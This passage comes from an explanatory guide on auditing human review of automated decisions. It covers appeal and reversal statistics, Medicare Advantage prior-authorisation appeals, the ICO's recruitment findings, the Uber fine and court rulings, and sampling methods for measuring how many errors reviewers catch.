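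### What to measure at this stage

Six measures together show whether people can get a review, how long it takes and what it changes.

| Measure | Calculation | Common distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people told | People who received a notice of the decision and of how to contest it, divided by all people affected | Counting letters sent to old addresses |
| Request rate | People who asked for a review, divided by people told | Leaving out objections by phone |
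| Age of the oldest request | Days since the agency received the oldest request still open | Restarting the clock when a case moves to another team |
| Share decided on time | Requests decided by the deadline, divided by all requests due in the period | Leaving out requests that are still open |
| Reversal rate | Decisions the reviewer changed fully or partly, divided by requests decided | Counting withdrawn requests as confirmed decisions |
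| Harm while waiting | Days without payment, and resulting debts, among people whose decisions the agency reversed | Counting only the money paid back |

Suppose 500 requests are due in a month. The agency has decided 350 of them, including 343 on time, and the remaining 150 are still open. If it counts only the decided requests, it will report that 98 per cent were on time, but the correct figure is 69 per cent (343 of 500). It could also hide the delay by extending the deadline for all 150, so it should report extensions separately.

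The request rate is more useful if the agency breaks it down by group. If 2 per cent of claimants object overall but hardly any of those over 70 do, the letter or the form may be too difficult for older people. The agency could test the letter by asking 50 people to read it and explain what they would do next. It could also have staff try to contest an invented suspension by post, phone and online, noting how long each route takes and where they get stuck.

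For every reversal, the reviewer should record whether the mistake was already visible in the file or became clear only with new evidence. If it was visible, the first reviewer missed it. If claimants keep winning with the same kind of document, the agency should request that document before it stops anyone's payments.

If the 20 successful claimants each wait 25 days, a single day's suspensions have caused a total of 500 days without income. The agency should also ask successful claimants what the delay cost them, for example in late fees, because its own records won't contain this.

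### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Of the 1,128 claimants whose payments stopped, 25 objected, and the second reviewer reversed 20 of those 25 decisions, a reversal rate of 80 per cent. About one in 20 of the agency's decisions was wrong, so the reversal rate alone would give a misleading picture of how often it errs.

Even if all the second reviews reached the right result, the 25 requests would show little about the other 1,103 decisions. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.8 per cent (20 of 1,128), if all of those were correct, to 99.6 per cent, if all were wrong. People who object are not a random sample, because someone who knows that the wages belong to a stranger has more reason to object than someone who forgot to declare a job.

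To find the error rate, the agency also has to examine decisions that nobody contested. Suppose it randomly samples 300 of these 1,103 decisions, which takes one reviewer ten days, and finds ten mistakes. That suggests about 37 mistakes among the uncontested decisions and 57 in total, or 5 per cent. The true rate is probably between 4 and 8 per cent, but it could be higher if the reviewer cannot detect some mistakes without the claimant's evidence.

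The sample also shows what share of the wrong decisions the second review corrected, which is more useful than the reversal rate. If about 57 decisions were wrong and the agency corrected 20 of them after an objection, the second review caught only about a third of the errors.

### How few people appeal in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers in the United States publish figures that show this problem on a large scale. Under Medicare Advantage, they cover people in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses these decisions. The data does not show which refusals involved automated systems, so it is evidence about appeals in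 general.

In 2024 the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5 per cent of these refusals (roughly 470,000), but 80.7 per cent of the appeals (roughly 380,000) succeeded at least in part. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

Appeals succeeded against about 9 per cent of all refusals and failed against about 2 per cent. So if every refusal had been appealed, anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent of the appeals could have succeeded. Nothing in the figures suggests that the unchallenged refusals were as weak as the challenged ones, but if they were, appealing every refusal would have overturned about 3.3 million.

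A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer made a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The patient may have had to wait for treatment either way, but the remedies differ. An insurer that misapplies its rules has to improve its decisions, while one that keeps receiving incomplete requests could ask for the missing document before refusing.

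Rates of appeal and success also vary widely between insurers. People appealed against 19.9 per cent of refusals in plans run by CVS Health, compared with 1.6 per cent at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. At Centene, 95.5 per cent of appeals succeeded, compared with 51 per cent at Kaiser. These differences could reflect the quality of the decisions, the treatments each insurer checks or how easy it is to appeal. A regulator could use them to choose which insurer to examine first, but would have to read a sample of refusals to know which explanation is right.

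### Correcting the cases nobody contested

One person's objection can help others if the agency looks for the cause. The ICO wants organisations to analyse the outcomes of these reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. Suppose 12 of the 20 reversals at the benefits agency involve the same batch of outdated wage records. If the log shows which data the system used for each proposal, the agency can list every suspension based on that batch, resume the payments and have reviewers re-examine the files. Some of the 36 wrongly suspended claimants who never objected would then get their money back.

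## Whether regulators, auditors and courts check the reviews

The benefits agency will find the claimants who never objected only if it decides to look for them. It has also set its own limits, kept its own logs and graded its own tests. Someone outside the agency could check all of this, but how useful the check is depends on the evidence they ask for.

A written policy describes what reviewers should do, and interviews show what reviewers and their managers believe the reviewers do. A log can show which documents reviewers opened, and recorded times show whether they had time to read them. Queue figures show whether the agency had enough staff. The inspector also needs data on outcomes, above all the catch rate, to learn whether the review works.

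### What employers told the ICO

In its spring 2026 study of recruitment tools, the ICO compared what employers said about human review with what their hiring managers did. Employers said they required managers to look at every candidate's score, but the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers, and in some cases did not intervene at all.

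The candidates who most needed a person to question the software were the least likely to have one read their applications. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

The ICO did well to check practice as well as policy, but it reports its findings on human involvement in words such as "most" and "frequently". It gives no review times, no number of applications per manager and no share of candidates whom managers rejected unread. It also doesn't describe the evidence it saw or say whether any rejected candidates would have suited the job. The study is therefore good evidence that managers often didn't look at applications, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have found by looking.

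The finding would have been much harder to dispute if it had included, for each employer, the number of applications a manager receives and the hours available to review them. A manager with six hours to review 500 applications can spend an average of 43 seconds on each, regardless of the instructions in the training material.

One of the main difficulties to emerge from a meeting the ICO held with interested groups was how to show that human involvement is more than token.

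Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. About 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight.

These organisations were reporting on their own practices. The employers in the recruitment study could have given the same answers in good faith, since their managers did look at a dashboard. The research also covers AI use in general, and the ICO notes that not all of it involves automated decisions about people. Proofreading an AI-written newsletter, for example, would also count as checking an output. For recruitment, the ICO mentions a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections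 entirely. Neither survey disproves the other, because they asked different people different questions.

The official estimate of how common automated decisions are also depends on how organisations describe their own decisions. In 2024, only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions, and 10 per cent of large ones did. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But this assumes that organisations can tell whether the involvement is meaningful, and most of the employers in the ICO's own recruitment study could not. The 1 per cent figure is probably too low, by an unknown amount. A regulator that inspected only organisations reporting automated decisions would miss those whose reviewers approve everything.

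The UK has a better starting point for central government, where departments must publish a register entry for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including one that scores Universal Credit claims for risk. Because the duty depends on influence, a department can't leave a tool off the register by saying that an official takes the final decision.

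### The fine on Uber

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no human review to assess when it fined Uber €824,990,000. It took the decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it suspected fraud, for example because a driver seemed to take detours to raise the fare, it temporarily suspended the account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, cooperated in the case and refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board adds that Uber also failed to inform drivers properly about the automated decisions, and that Uber has since stopped both violations.

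Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. According to Uber, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and a person reviewed each case before a suspension became permanent. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Paganini (2026) points out in *When the Algorithm Fires You* that Uber's appeal will have to establish whether the human reviews Uber describes already existed in those years or came later.

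That is a question of fact that good records could answer. For each of the 126 drivers, Uber's systems should contain a person's decision, timestamped before the deactivation. At 12 minutes per case, the benefits agency's rate, one inspector could check all 126 files for that decision in just over four days. A full check would take longer, because the 126 drivers cover only one year and one reason for deactivation. The public summaries of the Dutch decision do not identify the records the authority examined.

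The fine does not settle how good a review has to be. If no person looked at a case, the authority had no reason to decide whether two minutes would have been enough or the reviewer should have spoken to the driver. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site, the authority's deputy chair said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. A platform could do that by paying someone to click "confirm" on every deactivation, but it would still have to show that the clicks amounted to meaningful involvement.

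### The review that Uber could not prove

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had a claimed human review to examine when it ruled on three linked cases against Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. The drivers who brought the cases wanted to know how the companies' algorithms had treated them, and the court largely granted their requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings.

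One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that software had only taken the first step. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a program that used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team who then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts besides the program's output, so that they could confirm fraud or rule it out.

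The court was not convinced by this arrangement, because Uber did not show that the reviews happened as described. An auditor with a checklist might have approved it, since it had two reviewers, written instructions and a duty to look beyond the software. According to the summary in *April 2023*, from the pay and labour law website WageIndicator, the team worked in Kraków and nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The court saw no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

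The Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Turner (2023), a barrister, writes that this overturned the lower court's decision on this point and meant that the deactivations counted as solely automated. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, published by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, gives the same account. WageIndicator's summary ends by saying the opposite, that all cases involved meaningful human intervention, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts the summary's own description of the court's reasoning.

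The ruling and the fine mostly concern different steps in Uber's process. The court considered deactivations for fraud, which Uber's staff had supposedly decided on. The authority fined Uber for temporary suspensions over suspected fraud and for deactivations over low ratings, and found that no person had made those decisions.

The court said slightly more than the authority about what a review needs. Uber lost because it couldn't prove that its reviewers did more than confirm the program's output, so the court didn't need to say how many minutes or conversations would have been enough. The court's request for examples is still useful to other organisations. For example, the benefits agency should be able to list the suspensions its reviewers stopped, with the document that changed their minds in each case.

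Such a list would rebut the claim that the review is purely symbolic, but it would not show that the review is good. Even Team B, which changes proposals at random, could find seven good examples a day to show a judge.

### Who starts an investigation, and how long it takes

Both Uber cases began with drivers who wanted to know why they had lost their work. In 2020 the CNIL received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them, which it passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the period it covers.

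It may be several more years before anyone knows whether Uber has to pay. PPC Land reports a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. It also cites European statistics showing that about three in 10,000 Dutch cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. An organisation with a poor review process therefore faces a small chance of a very large penalty. Uber's penalty was about 1.85 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

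A regulator that waits for complaints will hear only from people who suspect something is wrong. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Most of the drivers also had help, first from a French human rights organisation and then, according to Sterling, from a Swiss digital rights group that helped them request their data. A benefits claimant whose payments stop for a month is unlikely to have such help.

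Requests for data can reveal facts before a regulator gets involved. Eurofound notes that the Amsterdam court did not let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. But one person's data shows only how an organisation handled that person's case, not whether the reviewer approved 300 others in the same hour.

### What evidence each case produced

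Three cases described earlier also belong in the comparison: the Dutch authority's questions to the tax office, the New York financial regulator's order about Block's backlog of alerts, and the patients' lawsuit against Cigna.

| Case | Evidence about the review | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment study by the ICO | Employers' statements, and evidence of how managers worked | Managers often did not examine low-scoring candidates | How long they spent, and how many mistakes they missed |
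| UK survey figures quoted by the ICO | Organisations' answers about themselves | Most say that they check AI outputs | Whether the checks find errors |
| Dutch questions to the tax office | The office's answers about its own tools | It reported human involvement for most of them | Whether the involvement was meaningful |
| Dutch fine on Uber | Not stated in the public summaries | Software deactivated accounts with no human involvement, which Uber disputes for permanent deactivations | How good a review must be |
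| Amsterdam rulings | A description of the process and its protocols, without examples or case numbers | Uber could not prove that the review was real | How much review would have been enough |
| New York order against Block | A queue, which grew from 18,000 alerts to over 169,000 | Staff could not keep up | Whether they judged the alerts they reached correctly |
| Lawsuit against Cigna | A time, the disputed average of 1.2 seconds | Nothing yet, since the court has not decided the facts | Whether the doctors examined the claims |

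Operational figures helped where someone obtained them. A backlog that grows more than ninefold in two years shows that there are too few reviewers, and a regulator can establish this without reopening any alerts.

The published evidence in these seven cases does not include a catch rate. Investigators asked whether a reviewer was present, whether the reviewer looked at the case, or whether the review was finished on time. They did not measure whether review made mistakes less likely to harm claimants, candidates or drivers. Lawyers don't always need that measurement, because showing that nobody was meaningfully involved is enough for Article 22. But an organisation could pass all of these inspections with reviewers who miss most errors.

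### The controls in the ICO's audit toolkit

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, is more specific about what an organisation should have in place. The ICO expects it to:

- log every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason;
- give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time;
- make sure they have suitable qualifications and training;
- make them independent and able to influence senior managers, and reflect this in job descriptions and reporting lines;
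- write a test plan for the system, including the sample size, the target accuracy and the errors it will tolerate;
- have a way to review or reverse a reviewer's decisions, for instance if one person's judgement turns out to be consistently poor;
- check the work of any outside company that carries out the reviews.

The toolkit also covers harm that reviewers can cause. If a system learns from past decisions, a reviewer who regularly makes wrong decisions can teach it the same mistakes. The ICO therefore wants a record of reviewers' overrides and of what they considered before deciding.

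An auditor can collect most of this evidence in a few days. It is harder to judge whether a caseload is manageable, because the toolkit doesn't specify a number of cases or minutes. The auditor should ask the benefits agency for the trial in which it timed careful reviews, and compare the result with the present caseload. Asking the head of the review team is less useful, because he or she will probably say the caseload is manageable, and an agency that has never held such a trial has no basis for saying so.

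The required accuracy targets apply to the system's outputs. The closest thing to a test of the reviewers' accuracy is "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information. The ICO's description is hard to follow, but the purpose appears to be the same as that of seeded cases. The toolkit lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider, so an organisation could do everything in the list above and never learn how many errors its reviewers catch.

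This is a weakness in the toolkit, and it would be easy to fix by moving the test into the list of expectations.

### How an outsider could audit the benefits agency

The auditor begins with the raw logs rather than a summary prepared for the visit, because whoever prepared the summary also decided what to leave out. The auditor chooses a past quarter without warning the agency and asks for complete exports from the scoring system, the review software and the payment system. If possible, the auditor watches the agency's technicians produce the files. The scoring system made 72,000 proposals in that quarter's 60 working days.

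Matching case numbers across the three exports can alone reveal serious faults. Suppose reviewers approved 67,680 suspensions and changed the other 4,320 proposals, but the payment system stopped 68,080 people's payments. Then 400 people lost their income without an approval on record. Some of these cases may have an innocent explanation, such as a death that the agency recorded elsewhere, so the auditor looks up each one.

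If the agency has no usable logs, the auditor should not substitute interviews for them. The Amsterdam court did not accept Uber's description of its review without evidence that the review had taken place, and an auditor can apply the same standard.

#### Choosing the files

The auditor needs both proposals that reviewers approved and proposals they changed. A simple random sample of 750 files would contain only about 45 changed proposals, too few to judge the changes. It is better to draw 600 files at random from the approvals and 150 from the changes, then weight the results by each group's share of all files.

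The auditor must choose the files, and the agency must not know which ones until the exports are complete. If the agency chose, it would pick cases that show careful work, and with a week's notice it could improve the notes in a file.

In recruitment, an auditor should draw extra files from the lowest scores, where the ICO found that managers stopped reading. At the benefits agency, the extra files should come from the highest scores, which make a suspension look most obviously right. The auditor needs a sample only for questions that someone has to read a file to answer. A program can count how often reviewers opened the wage record across all 72,000 cases.

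#### Comparing cases with working hours

Next, the auditor compares the number of cases with the hours that reviewers worked. The agency says that it reviews every proposal and spends 12 minutes on each, which would take 14,400 hours for 72,000 proposals. Payroll and the rota show an average of 31 reviewers at work, with six hours a day for reviews. That makes only 11,160 hours, so the agency's two claims cannot both be true.

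In those hours, reviewers could have spent at most 9.3 minutes per case on average. This limit doesn't depend on how the review software measures active time. It is also generous, because reviewers could reach it only if they never paused or did other work during those hours.

The auditor should repeat the calculation for each day, because a quarter with a tolerable average may include a day on which 25 reviewers decided 1,800 cases, leaving five minutes per case. Anyone who wants to know when reviewers were most likely to skip steps should start with that day's files.

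Payroll records can also show that the named reviewer didn't make a decision. If the log contains 40 approvals by someone who was on holiday, a colleague or a program used that person's account, and the agency can't say who decided those cases.

#### Watching reviewers at work

Reviewers are likely to be more careful with an auditor beside them, so their pace that day is a poor guide to their usual pace. Comparing the two can still help show what a reviewer needs. Someone who takes 11 minutes under observation but took four on similar files last month knows how to do a proper review, but something in the ordinary working day prevents it. That reviewer needs more time or a different target. A reviewer who takes four minutes both times may not know which steps to carry out and needs training.

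The auditor should choose the reviewers and the hours at random, and include the last hour of the day. An auditor who sits at the reviewer's desk can also see things that a log doesn't record, such as a screen that cuts off long employer names or a colleague who answers questions from across the room.

An auditor can usefully ask each reviewer, without a manager present, to demonstrate how they would stop a suspension and to describe what happened the last time they did. A reviewer who has to search for the right button has probably not used it recently. Reviewers may also describe difficult conversations with a supervisor, which policy documents would not record.

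#### Deciding the sample again

In the last step, experienced officials from outside the agency decide the 750 sampled cases again. They see each file as it was on the day of the original decision, without the score, the proposal, the first reviewer's decision or any later objection. Two officials decide each case separately, and a third settles any disagreement. At 12 minutes a case, the two decisions take 300 hours, or one week for ten people. That is a lot of time, but little compared with the 11,160 hours that the agency spent on review in the same quarter.

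Suppose the officials reject 32 of the 600 approved suspensions and find that 25 of the 150 changes were mistakes. Over the whole quarter, that would mean about 3,600 wrong suspensions went ahead and reviewers correctly stopped another 3,600, so they caught about half of the errors. With a sample of this size, the true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent.

The agency may prefer to announce that the officials agreed with its reviewers in 94 per cent of cases. This is correct for the quarter as a whole, but the two groups would often agree by chance, because the reviewers approved 94 per cent of proposals and the officials would have approved 90 per cent. If the reviewers had changed 6 per cent of the proposals at random, they would still have agreed with the officials 85 per cent of the time.

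A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the unrounded chance figure of 85.2 per cent, the agency's reviewers score (0.94 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.59. Reviewers who changed decisions at random would score 0. An auditor who publishes a rate of agreement should therefore also publish kappa or the catch rate.

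The officials can be wrong too. If the two officials who decide each case often disagree, the benefit rules may be unclear, and the auditor should not blame the agency's reviewers for every decision that differs from the officials'. It also helps to include some files that the system never flagged among those the officials decide, as with the agency's own reviewers.

The auditor should tell the agency about the 32 wrong suspensions without waiting for the final report, because some of the people affected may still be without their money.
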